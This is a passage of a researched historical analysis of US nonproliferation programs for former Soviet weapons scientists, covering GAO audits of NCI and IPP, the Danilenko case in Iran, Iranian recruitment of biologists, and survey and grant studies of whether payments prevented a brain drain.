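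Russia had reasons besides habit to be cautious about access to the cities. Some Russian officials alleged that NCI was a way for the United States to get weapons data, and Minatom's first deputy minister said that the program's slow progress strengthened their case. Another Minatom official told GAO that access would improve as more NCI money reached the cities, but the Americans found it hard to attract investment without better access.

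Distance, poor economic conditions in Russia and the scientists' lack of business experience also put investors off. Italian officials planning a smaller European program concluded that the cities could not support lasting businesses in the foreseeable future. They proposed hiring older weapons scientists, whom they considered the greater risk, to do environmental and energy research for European customers. The plan would have needed continuing contracts, but it did not require companies to move into a closed city.

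Several technoparks and business incubators inside Sarov had failed to attract many investors, so in 2005 NTI helped pay for a new one just outside the city's fence. It contributed $1 million to the project and another $1 million to a fund that made interest-free loans to businesses in Sarov. By 2005, the fund had created three new companies.

### The 2007 audit of IPP

IPP lasted longer than NCI and spent far more, about $309 million by 2007. The Energy Department reported that the program had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. In December 2007, GAO reported that the department had overstated both figures.

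GAO selected 207 of IPP's 929 projects and found complete payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. More than half, 3,472, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They had received about $10 million of the $25 million paid to participants. IPP required at least 60 percent of each project's staff to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. At least 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

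The Energy Department objected that GAO had chosen the projects by judgment rather than at random. GAO agreed that the percentages could not be applied to IPP as a whole, but the sample was large enough to show a serious problem even if the other projects were better. It is harder to know whether participants told the truth about their experience, because the main evidence was their own declarations, which their institutes and governments certified. After Pentagon auditors found in 2005 that 90 percent of the people on one project had no weapons experience, laboratory officials insisted that the scientists had been told not to discuss their weapons work. That may explain some cases, but GAO found that scientists on that project had been free to declare their backgrounds on the payment forms.

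The Energy Department canceled one $250,000 project in July 2007 after its Russian leader told GAO, which was visiting his institute that month, that neither he nor the institute had ever done biological weapons work. An American laboratory official had been confident that the project supported former biological weapons scientists. The people on a project could also change after its approval. One proposal listed 27 people, but IPP eventually paid 152.

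#### Counting the jobs

The job figures came from an unaudited annual survey of companies and institutes. One large American company estimated its number by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by an average engineer's salary. A Moscow physics institute reported 350 jobs, but its officials could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. IPP claimed another 510 jobs from a project on thorium, an alternative to uranium as a nuclear fuel. More than 400 of these depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and by 2007 no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

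The department itself counted 898 of the 2,790 jobs as part-time. If all 2,790 were real, IPP had spent about $111,000 on each, more than twice NCI's early cost per job. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IPP, because the same money also supplemented thousands of salaries when institutes could not pay them.

### No plan for stopping

Officials had not decided when either program's work would be finished. The 2001 audit found that NCI had no target for the number of scientists it would help, no schedule and no estimate of its future costs. A former senior official said that the Energy Department needed an "end point" for each city. In 2007, department officials told GAO that IPP did not need an exit strategy yet.

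IPP aimed to reach 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. These targets were based on a 1991 estimate that the former Soviet Union had 60,000 experts who might sell their knowledge. By 2006 the department put the number at about 35,000, but it kept the old targets. The targets also counted only the people IPP helped, so they could not show which institutes still posed a risk.

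By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes interviewed by the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) said that salaries arrived regularly and that there was little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. One Ukrainian institute had a new marble foyer and a collection of fine art. Officials at ten institutes said that money from the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a program meant to reduce the danger from Soviet-era weapons experts had partly become a way for their institutes to hire new staff.

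The State Department, which funded the American share of the ISTC's work, had shown that a plan was possible by drawing up criteria for ending support, including whether an institute paid salaries regularly and attracted other funding. But the Energy Department was still running 35 projects at 17 institutes that, by these criteria, no longer needed help. The State Department considered the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow, ready to manage without support from 2003, and IPP had since funded six new projects there and at a related company.

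IPP also expanded to Iraq and Libya at the State Department's request, and began to support an American plan to spread civilian nuclear power. A senior official said this was to keep the program relevant. The United States may have had good security reasons to help Iraqi and Libyan scientists, but American laboratories spent 97 percent of the money for Libya.

The Energy Department agreed with eight of GAO's 11 recommendations. It rejected the main one, a full reassessment of whether IPP was still needed, because it had reviewed its work with weapons scientists in 2004 and 2006. GAO replied that those reviews had covered several programs together, including NCI, which no longer existed.

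Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that the audit caused trouble in Congress. Some institutes with IPP projects also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr, Iran. At a hearing in February 2008, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman denied that IPP was helping Iran's nuclear program and said that scientists were paid only when they delivered a product, but he did not know whether some of the money went to the institutes' overhead. The administration still asked for another $24 million for IPP for 2009.

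### How NCI ended

NCI's 1998 agreement was due to expire on 22 September 2003. The United States refused to renew it without stronger protection against lawsuits over accidents and other problems in its projects. According to Kucia's *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs*, American officials wanted the terms of the 1992 agreement on Nunn-Lugar aid, which Russia's parliament had never accepted. Russia would not give all Americans working on the projects a blanket exemption from liability. Six members of the US Congress asked President George W. Bush to extend the program while the talks continued, but their request failed.

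Three days before the deadline, the two countries' energy ministers signed a protocol that let existing projects continue but allowed no new ones, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Cities Program Ends*. On the same day the United States agreed to fund a $9 million medical imaging facility for cancer patients in Snezhinsk. The governments gave themselves three years to finish the remaining work.

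The liability dispute had stopped NCI from growing in 2003, but the program ended in 2006 because neither government wanted it enough to save it. On 15 September 2006 the two countries signed a liability agreement for a separate plutonium disposal program, according to NNSA's *U.S. and Russia Sign Liability Protocol* (2006). American officials said that its terms would apply to future programs too, but NCI still expired a week later. By then the Russian economy had recovered, and some Russian officials said that they no longer needed American help to keep people in the closed cities employed. Moscow had also grown warier of American access to sensitive nuclear programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russia effort to contain nuclear experts fades*. Some American officials agreed that the program had become less relevant.

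Yuri Yudin, a former weapons scientist who ran an NCI-funded research center in Sarov, told the newspaper that the program had enjoyed "considerable success" but was far from finished. Supporters and officials credited NCI with about 1,600 jobs. If that number was more reliable than IPP's, NCI had created about 5 percent of the jobs needed by Russia's lowest estimate. More job losses were coming, because Russia planned to close its last three plutonium reactors, in Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, over the next several years.

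## 1992 to 2011: what weapons knowledge left, and how

There is little public evidence that former Soviet weapons specialists sold what they knew, and much of it comes from intelligence agencies or from newspapers quoting unnamed scientists. The best-documented case is Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist from Snezhinsk who worked in Iran for about six years.

### Danilenko in Iran

Danilenko spent about 30 years at Snezhinsk's weapons institute. A by-product of explosives research there was nanodiamonds, tiny synthetic diamonds that industry uses for grinding and polishing. In 1995, while looking for work, he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered to help Iran make them, according to RFE/RL.

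In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop an explosive system of a type used in nuclear weapons, along with the instruments for monitoring its tests. The agency did not name the expert, but newspapers soon identified him as Danilenko. The IAEA had met him and confirmed through three separate routes that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. It wrote that he was there "ostensibly" to help make nanodiamonds, and that he also lectured on explosion physics. One member state had told the agency that he worked on nuclear weapons for much of his career.

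The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that a confidential part of the report also described Danilenko helping with computer models of warheads. He told RFE/RL that this was ridiculous, because he was a "computer dummy" and understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics". He said he had only lectured on making diamonds with explosives, and that Iran would not have let him leave so freely if he had known its secrets. This last argument is weak, since the Iranians could have learned a lot from his lectures without telling him why they wanted to know. According to Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, he admitted to the IAEA that he could not rule out other uses of the information he had provided.

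Porter (2011) argued in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start of his career. Danilenko's own articles make this hard to believe. Gorwitz points out that Danilenko described doing pioneering diamond research in the early 1960s but never said what else he did at Snezhinsk, and that his first published paper, in 1987, was about explosions. It seems fair to call him a weapons expert, but this shows only what he could have taught the Iranians.

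David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, called the idea that Danilenko had only helped with nanodiamonds "preposterous". He told RFE/RL that the man who hired Danilenko, Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, ran the center in charge of Iran's entire secret nuclear effort. Porter (2011), in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, replied that Shahmoradi was still at Sharif University in 1995, and that Sharif was a logical place for diamond research. But Porter's evidence for the second point is a nanotechnology institute that Sharif founded in 2005, ten years too late to explain the contract.

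Albright also mentioned a 2003 Iranian test that used a measuring instrument Danilenko had described in a co-authored paper more than ten years earlier. This is the most specific link between his work and weapons research, although the Iranians could have read the paper without meeting him. Even the institute's own assessment, *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* by Albright, Brannan and colleagues, says only that he "may have been important" to Iran's work.

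#### The chamber at Parchin

Member states had told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. The agency used one of Danilenko's publications to confirm some of the chamber's design features. In *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*, Kelley (2016), a former IAEA inspector, doubted that the chamber had ever existed. He thought the information probably came from a book about a planned Russian project unrelated to Iran. He also argued that Iran could not have removed about 900 tonnes of steel and concrete without the work showing up in satellite images. IAEA officials who visited the building in September 2015 found no chamber.

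In 2018 Israeli agents removed part of a nuclear weapons archive from a warehouse in Tehran. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), in *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, report that it includes many photographs of the chamber and its experiments. None of the researchers read Farsi, and they saw only what Israeli officials had chosen to show them. They could not authenticate the documents, which Iran says are not genuine, but they found the archive convincing because it was very detailed and closely matched public records. If they are right, Kelley was wrong about the chamber, but that would not show that Danilenko built it. Porter notes that even Albright conceded in 2011 that the IAEA had not established Danilenko's involvement.

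#### How strong is the case?

The IAEA was more cautious in its final assessment (2015) than it had been four years earlier, writing that Iran "could have benefitted" from the expert. By then Iran had confirmed that he was in the country from 1996 to 2001, but said he was there only to work on nanodiamonds. So nobody disputes that a former Snezhinsk specialist spent years in Iran, and he has not denied lecturing on subjects related to explosives. Given his background and what Iran was developing at the time, his teaching probably helped weapons research, but there is no good evidence that he intended this. Gorwitz acknowledges that open sources do not show how much he shared.

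The grant programs were poorly placed to reach him. ISTC grants went to teams at weapons institutes, and by 1995 Danilenko had left his.

He may not have been the only one. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that more than a dozen foreign experts, from several countries, had helped Iran's weapons program. Arnold's co-authors included Matthew Bunn, who had helped propose the Nuclear Cities Initiative. The group concluded that the concern about a nuclear brain drain "was warranted", and that policies against it might have worked less well than people had hoped. But their report does not identify the other experts or their countries. Some of them may have had no connection with the Soviet Union, because Iran was also a customer of the black-market network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

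### Offers to biological weapons scientists

Iran also looked for biologists. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Jonathan Tucker, Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) cites a former senior official's estimate that the Soviet biological weapons program had employed about 70,000 people. Most of them worked outside the nuclear cities, but their institutes had lost funding in the same way.

In December 1998 the *New York Times* reported that Iran had offered former weapons biologists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova as much as $5,000 a month. The usual Russian salary was $100 a month, and an ISTC grant paid $400 to $700.

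There is good evidence that Iran was recruiting. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) describes how reporters found Iranian business cards at several institutes near Moscow, where the directors acknowledged the visits. Valeriy Lipkin, the deputy director of another institute, said it had turned down an Iranian proposal in 1997 to work temporarily in Tehran. The visitors usually asked about scientific exchanges or trade, but two scientists said the Iranians had specifically invited them to help develop biological weapons.

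The evidence that anyone accepted is weaker. Scientists told the reporters that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. Schweitzer, summarizing the same reporting, writes that two people knew of about six who had traveled there. Neither he nor Tucker names these colleagues or describes their work in Iran, and some may only have visited.

At least one weapons scientist approached a foreign government himself. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he had been desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992. The next year he tried the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He reportedly got no reply from either. The story is probably true, since it reflects badly on him. It suggests that finding a buyer could be harder than many people assumed in 1992.

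### Reports without confirmation

Several other reports would be important if true, but each depends on a single source or on sources that outsiders cannot check. The table grades them by how much support they have.

| Report | Where it came from | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A Hong Kong company offered clients hundreds of former Soviet missile and nuclear experts (1993) | A leaflet Schweitzer found in Russia | Good evidence of the offer; none that anyone took a job |
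| Russian experts gave Iran's biological program a "quantum leap forward" (1995) | London's *Sunday Times* | Weak; no independent confirmation |
| The director of a Russian plant-disease institute gave Iranians information on destroying crops (1998) | Kommersant | Moderate; the report names him and describes a particular trip |
| An Iranian general signed up several Russian scientists, some for a year (1999) | An Iranian opposition group | Weak; the group was campaigning against the government it accused |
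| Chinese aerospace organizations recruited retired weapons specialists in the Urals (1990s) | Reports cited by Schweitzer | Weak; no names or numbers |

### Theft, espionage and working from home

The most detailed account of theft by an insider describes a case from before the crisis. Domaradskij wrote that in 1984 a scientist named Anisimov, who was moving from a military laboratory to another weapons institute, stole a sample of a disease strain he had developed, to use for his doctorate. A laboratory analysis traced the sample to his old workplace, but senior officials covered up the theft. The strain did not reach a foreign state, but Anisimov stole it when Soviet controls were at their strictest.

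In the most serious report from the nuclear cities, the regional head of Russia's Federal Security Service announced in late 1998 the arrest of an employee of a Sarov institute for trying to sell weapons documents to agents of Iraq and Afghanistan. The official blamed such behavior on workers' financial hardship. The service was in the best position to know, but it had an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders could not check the claim. Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that there were few documented cases of nuclear specialists breaking Russia's secrecy rules.

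There is even less evidence of consulting from home by e-mail or fax. Tucker suggested that some scientists could be "moonlighting by modem", but he gave no example, and no confirmed case seems to have become public since. He reported that foreign agents had approached biologists living in Russia for information and designs, often under cover of legitimate business, which suggests there was demand for such help. To catch anyone who supplied it, the authorities would have had to find a few suspicious messages among ordinary business correspondence, or have a source inside the buyer's program.

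### Sales with official approval

Danilenko and the biologists dealt with Iran as individuals, but ministries and institutes made much larger deals. In January 1995 Minatom signed a contract to complete a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, for about $800 million. The contract was worth almost three times as much as all the projects the ISTC's Moscow center had funded by March 2001.

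Selling a power reactor was legal under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors checked Bushehr once it was running. But Minister Mikhailov had also agreed to negotiate the sale of a centrifuge plant, which could have enriched uranium for weapons. President Yeltsin dropped that part of the deal in May 1995 after American protests. The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Denies Iran Link* (2011) quotes the response of Minatom's successor, Rosatom, to the reports about Iran, which was that it had no role in the country's nuclear projects apart from Bushehr and medical isotopes. That may have been accurate in 2011, but Minatom had once been willing to sell much more.

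It is harder to tell who approved the missile sales. The United States imposed sanctions on seven Russian organizations in July 1998 and on three more in January 1999 over help for Iran's missile or nuclear programs. One of them was the Moscow Aviation Institute, a leading engineering university. The Russian government denied approving such help and had opened its own investigations, so some institutes may have acted without its permission. Even if they did, an engineer working on the contract could reasonably have assumed that the director had approved it.

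In Iraq, UN weapons inspectors found clearer evidence of official Russian involvement. In 1997 they discovered a confidential document about negotiations with an official Russian delegation, which had agreed in July 1995 to sell Iraq a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel. The Iraqis said it was for making animal feed, but they had used a similar plant to produce biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Tucker writes that it is not known whether Russia delivered the vessel.

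Knowledge could also leave with official approval. Schweitzer thought that in the early 1990s information was most likely to leave Russia during short, officially sanctioned trips abroad. He also thought the security services might interpret the secrecy rules more loosely if officials in Moscow considered the payment high enough. An approved contract could therefore include conversations that would have been a crime for a scientist acting alone.

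Grants to individuals could not stop this, because a scientist who went to Iran on an institute's orders was following the rules. The ISTC also needed the Russian government's consent for every project, so it could not police that government's exports.

The United States could threaten the sellers with sanctions or the loss of aid. Schweitzer found that these threats did not intimidate Russian organizations, which weighed the money they might lose against the money they would earn. Better pay for scientists would not have changed that calculation. In 2024, many years after the wage crisis had ended, Iranian scientists were still visiting Russian military institutes in search of technology with possible weapons uses, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarized by Israel Hayom (2025).

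### How much can one recruit pass on?

Several scholars have argued since 1992 that the ability to make a nuclear weapon belongs mostly to teams. Much of the alarm that year rested on the assumption that a weapons scientist who went abroad would take that ability along. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who had interviewed American bomb designers, concluded that design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Designers acquired their judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests.

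MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with good information about an existing bomb still needed years to build one. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. This example only partly supports their point, because Soviet engineers also had to build the plants that made the plutonium, which would have taken years however well they understood the design.

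Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made a similar argument about biological weapons, partly from interviews with people who had worked on them. Vogel criticized officials for treating biology as a set of recipes that anyone with the right document could follow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley put more weight on organization, arguing that a program needs people with different skills, managers who can get them to cooperate, and enough stability to learn from its failures. The Soviet program had trouble moving production between its own sites, even when it sent experienced staff along with the documents. A foreign government that hired one of those people would have had much more trouble.

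Danilenko's case supports this argument only in part. He specialized in one part of the problem, and Iran had no nuclear weapon when he left or when it halted its main weapons program in 2003. But a lack of skill does not seem to have been the main obstacle. According to Arnold and colleagues, the archive appears to show that by 2003 Iran had completed a design and was preparing to manufacture weapons, but had hardly any centrifuges running to produce the uranium. Iran's leaders chose to halt the program.

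Iran was also well placed to use what Danilenko knew. It already had teams, a budget and several foreign weapon designs, and he taught there in person over several years, which is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. Gorwitz thinks expertise like Danilenko's could have saved Iran years of research.

In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly estimated that only about 500 former Soviet specialists were a proliferation concern, since few people could lead a weapons program. Schweitzer thought this was far too low, because most countries of concern already had leaders and were looking for narrower specialists, engineers and technicians to solve particular problems.

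The tacit-knowledge argument is therefore most reassuring about buyers who are starting from nothing. A terrorist group could do very little with one explosives specialist, but an established program might need exactly that person and could keep the benefit after the specialist went home. Israeli officials estimate that about 70 percent of the staff of Iran's original weapons program later moved to its successor organization.

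### Why the known cases are not a count

Almost everyone involved in a sale had a reason to keep it secret. Albright thought Danilenko would risk arrest under Russia's secrecy laws if he admitted helping Iran's weapons program. An institute director who reported a leak could lose foreign grants, and the buyer would want to hide that it was building a weapon.

The cases that became public were unusually easy to notice. The missile engineers from Miass tried to leave through an international airport in a large group. Danilenko had published papers under his own name and went to a country that the IAEA then investigated for years, with information from more than ten governments. No inspectors examined North Korea's missile program in the same way, so a specialist working there would have been much less likely to attract attention.

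Even in Iran, the public list seems to have been very incomplete. Before the archive appeared, Danilenko was the only expert from the Soviet weapons program whom outsiders had publicly linked to Iran's effort. If Israeli officials are right that there were more than a dozen foreign helpers, most were not publicly identified despite years of close scrutiny. The number of known cases in other countries can't be scaled up by the same factor, because nobody has said how many of Iran's helpers came from the former Soviet Union.

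Emigration statistics don't show how much weapons knowledge left. Russia officially counted 4,084 researchers working abroad in 1996 on assignments of more than three months. Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries engaged in activities that worried the West, but the figures grouped these countries under "other". Someone who sold advice during a two-week trip would not appear in the figures.

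The published record can exaggerate the problem as well. Several accounts of biologists going to Iran repeat the same newspaper investigation, so a reader who treated them as separate cases would count the same five or six people more than once. Schweitzer, who had worked with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, believed in 2000 that few specialists had sold their secrets. He had better contacts than most outsiders, but the people he talked to would have had strong reasons to hide a sale from him. Researchers later surveyed Russian scientists about their willingness to work abroad, which did not require detecting any sales but could not establish how many had taken place.

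## 2002 to 2017: did the payments prevent a brain drain?

Few weapons scientists would have sold their knowledge if the grants had worked, or if most scientists were unwilling or unable to sell it anyway. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to estimate what the same people would have done without the money. The National Research Council's 1996 evaluation had no comparison group, and the programs mostly counted the people they had paid. Deborah Ball, the Livermore analyst, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective. Their survey was, to Ball's knowledge, the first study to compare participants systematically with other scientists.

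### A survey of 600 scientists

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a 2002–2003 survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. About 21 percent of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 percent among Western grant recipients and 25 percent among the others. Ball concluded in a December 2004 lecture that "the programs work", according to the Wilson Center's summary.

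The percentages do not quite fit together. If half the scientists had grants, 12 and 25 percent would average 18.5 percent. An average of 21 percent would mean that only about 31 percent had grants. Missing answers might explain the mismatch, or the 12 and 25 percent might be adjusted for differences between the two groups, while the 21 percent is a simple count.

The 13-point gap between the groups is too large to be a fluke of sampling. With about 300 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6 points only about one time in 20. The true margin of error is somewhat wider, because the respondents came from only 20 institutes and colleagues at the same institute share a director and a pay scale.

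Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were also less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the rest. If the grant recipients were older than the others, or more likely to live in or near Moscow, those differences would explain part of the gap. The Wilson Center's summary gives no figure for the gap among scientists of the same age, sex and location.

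GAO criticized IPP for paying people too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The age result complicates that criticism, because younger scientists seem to have been more open to a foreign offer, though most of them would have had less weapons knowledge to sell.

### Did the grants cause the difference?

To get a Western grant, a scientist had to hear about it, write a proposal and satisfy reviewers from the donor countries, so grantees were not a random sample of scientists. They probably already had more Western contacts than other scientists and better prospects of a job in Europe or America. Many of them might have had no interest in working for Iran even if the ISTC had never existed.

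Ball and Gerber had a partial answer to this. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants. Both groups had won grants, so the gap is unlikely to come only from grant winners being more capable or energetic. But scientists who already felt drawn to the West would have been more likely to seek Western money, which could also explain the gap. The unsuccessful applicants would have made a better comparison group, since they had sought Western money too. However, there were only about 70 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who had never applied.

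The State Department's ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own work. If respondents knew this, those with grants had a reason not to express interest in working for Iran. Ball also worked for one of the Energy Department's laboratories, which as a group had proposed and managed many of the aid projects. Both facts would tend to make the programs look better, though neither suggests that the researchers were dishonest.

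Minatom refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out Sarov, Snezhinsk and the other nuclear cities. The finding that weapons experience made no difference is only weak evidence that nuclear designers would have answered like everyone else, because designers in the closed cities lived under tighter controls and had fewer other ways to earn money than the weapons scientists in the survey.

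Many scientists who were willing to work abroad were not trying to. In Tikhonov's survey, 14 percent of experts in the nuclear cities said they would like to work outside Russia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001), and only about a third of the nuclear specialists willing to work abroad were looking for a job there. A larger share of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey said they would consider working in four hostile countries. The two surveys covered different groups, but the gap is probably also due to people saying they would "consider" things they would not like to do. Ball and Gerber also asked about moving to another country, so we can infer little from their results about who would have answered a foreign client's questions from home.

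If the grants caused the entire gap, they reduced the number of scientists willing to consider working in a hostile state from 250 to 120 in every 1,000. That would be a large effect for a part-time research grant. But 750 would have been unwilling without a grant, so even on this generous assumption, most of the scientists' restraint did not come from the money.

### The Soros emergency grants

There is much better evidence on what grants did for ordinary Russian scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studied the $500 emergency grants that George Soros's International Science Foundation gave to more than 28,000 people. In 1993, $500 was about a year's salary for a scientist, because dollar wages were even lower then than in the mid-1990s.

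The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple rule. Scientists who had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 could get the grant by applying. They also had to state that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and meant to spend most of 1993 on research, though nobody checked afterward whether they did.

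Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science* explains the method, called a regression discontinuity design, with two imaginary physicists in Moscow, of about the same age and in similar fields. Each published two papers in 1992. One also published a paper in 1988 and qualified for the grant, while the other's earlier paper came out in 1987 and did not count. The date of one paper has very little to do with a physicist's talent or desire to leave. If many people just above the grant cutoff later did better than those just below it, the grant is the most likely reason.

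The eligibility line only partly determined who had a grant. Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names and publications placed some recipients on the wrong side. Scientists just above the line were only 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant than those just below it, and they published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. Since only 15 in every 100 had a grant because of the rule, each grant must have added nearly seven times as many, or about 2.6 papers. Ganguli's fuller estimate, which allows for trends on either side of the line, is that a grant added 1.9 papers to the 1.7 that scientists just below the line published.

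In the draft, Ganguli also estimates that a $500 grant raised the chance of still being in science between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50 percent. Ganguli suggests that the money may have supported people through the worst of the crisis and kept them in touch with other researchers. But the multiplication by seven magnifies any error, and the result applies only to scientists near the three-paper line. As a check, Ganguli repeated the analysis for people just short of a fourth paper, all of whom qualified, and found no jump in publications.

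The 2017 version confirms that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, kept people in science and had long-lasting effects, even though Soros had always meant the foundation as a stopgap. According to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, he was cutting it back after about three years, and other donors had not followed with more permanent grants.

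#### The effect on emigration

In theory, $500 could have affected emigration either way. A scientist who could not afford food might no longer need to leave, but one who already wanted to leave could buy a plane ticket. The 2011 draft found no significant effect overall, but among Moscow scientists who kept publishing, grants reduced emigration by 32 percentage points. Ganguli thinks emigration was a more realistic option in Moscow, which had the embassies and the main international airport. A second grant of $1,000 was for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. It seems to have made the leaders more likely to emigrate, perhaps because it kept them productive enough to get a job abroad.

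The abstract of the 2017 version reports effects on publications and careers but does not mention one on emigration, so the Moscow figure is best treated as tentative. The results from outside Moscow are probably a better guide to the closed cities. Outside Moscow, the grants kept people in science but did not measurably change how many left the country, presumably because leaving was hard with or without the $500 grant.

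The grants went to basic researchers who published openly, mostly outside weapons work. Ganguli also detected emigration by looking for a foreign address on a scientist's later papers, so the data could not distinguish someone who joined a secret weapons program abroad and stopped publishing from someone who stayed in Russia and left science.

Keeping a weapons scientist in science may not reduce the risk of a leak. A physicist who becomes a trader gradually loses touch with the field and may earn enough to ignore foreign offers, but nobody supervises a former employee.

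The ISTC could have supported a similar test on actual weapons scientists. In 2001 the State Department had more proposals that met its criteria than it could fund. If it had chosen among them by lottery, researchers could have compared the funded and unfunded teams several years later and learned much more than from any survey of intentions.

### Weiner's critique

Sharon Weiner, an international relations scholar at American University, thinks the programs' problems began in Washington. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State ran five main programs between them, and each had to show Congress results. In earlier research based on archives and interviews, Weiner concluded that the programs had come to emphasize how many people they engaged more than whether those people had weapons skills or found new jobs. An agency that reports how many scientists it has paid looks better if it pays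 many people a little than if it spends years finding one warhead designer a permanent job.

Weiner's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (The Diplomat, 2011) describes the shortcuts that resulted. The Defense Department worked mostly with institutes that made conventional weapons, hoping that the nuclear, chemical and biological ones would follow their example. Some programs asked scientists to mark their weapons skills on a checklist, which officials rarely verified. Institute managers had reason to encourage exaggeration, since a team with more weapons experts was more likely to get money. One program treated anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential biological weapons scientist.

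Weiner estimates that at least half of the programs' resources went to people with no relevant weapons skills. This may be a little high, because in the IPP projects that GAO examined, the more than half of participants who claimed no weapons experience received only about 40 percent of the pay. But GAO sampled only one program, and some of the others chose people even more loosely.

The agencies' interests explain only some of what Weiner criticizes. Russia was reluctant to provide a list of its weapons experts, mostly for security reasons, and Weiner accepts that insisting on one might have stalled cooperation indefinitely. An agency with no concern for its own budget would have met the same reluctance. The agencies' interests better explain why the programs later did not check people's claims or set an end date, though they could have done both.

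Weiner also objects that the programs focused on the wrong kind of leak. They supported people who still worked at the institutes, which excluded Danilenko. They were also based on the assumption that a scientist who wanted to sell knowledge would move abroad, so they gave too little attention to the internet and to what Russians presented at conferences in places like Iran. Parrish and Robinson (2000) had already warned that weapons knowledge was increasingly leaving through the training of foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

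#### The case for the programs

Ball and Gerber judged the programs an overall success, and Ball wanted governments to keep funding them. In their survey, 61 percent of scientists agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged their colleagues to do more work with nonmilitary applications.

Much of this is compatible with Weiner's findings. A part-time grant can make a scientist less interested in an Iranian offer without leading to a permanent civilian job. Weiner's evidence is strongest on jobs and on the choice of recipients, while Ball and Gerber's is about what the recipients were willing to do. They disagree more directly about whether the money reached the people who mattered, and the audits support Weiner on that point.

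The programs can also be defended as insurance. One experienced specialist could save a foreign weapons program years of work, so even a poorly targeted program might be worth its cost if it stopped one or two specialists from giving that help. This is a reasonable argument for spending something, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend, or whether grants were better than alternatives such as decent pensions for the retired designers whom the programs mostly missed.

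### Other explanations for the few known cases

The timing of the grants weakens the case that they deserve most of the credit for preventing a brain drain. The first ISTC grants came more than two years after the alarm began, and few departures had been confirmed by then. The years with the most grants were also not the years of greatest need.

Russia's economic recovery has the opposite problem as an explanation, because it came too late. Wages in the nuclear cities were least reliable between 1996 and 1998. *From Crisis to Transition*, a focus-group study of Russian nuclear physicists, describes a later period when state funding had stabilized and scientists could again earn a decent living. It attributes this partly to Russian and foreign grants, so the effects of the recovery and the programs are hard to separate. Together they could explain why the danger faded after the 1990s, but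 not why so few people are known to have left during that decade.

Exit controls were in force throughout, and they are the simplest explanation for why hardly any designers from Sarov or Snezhinsk are known to have moved to a hostile country. Weapons researchers may not have resented the controls much, since a majority of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of limits on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

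The same scientists said they felt strongly responsible for how others used their research and that Russia's interests mattered more than their own. People tend to describe themselves flatteringly in surveys, so these answers deserve some skepticism. Still, three-quarters of those without Western grants ruled out the four hostile states, though they would have lost nothing by answering differently.

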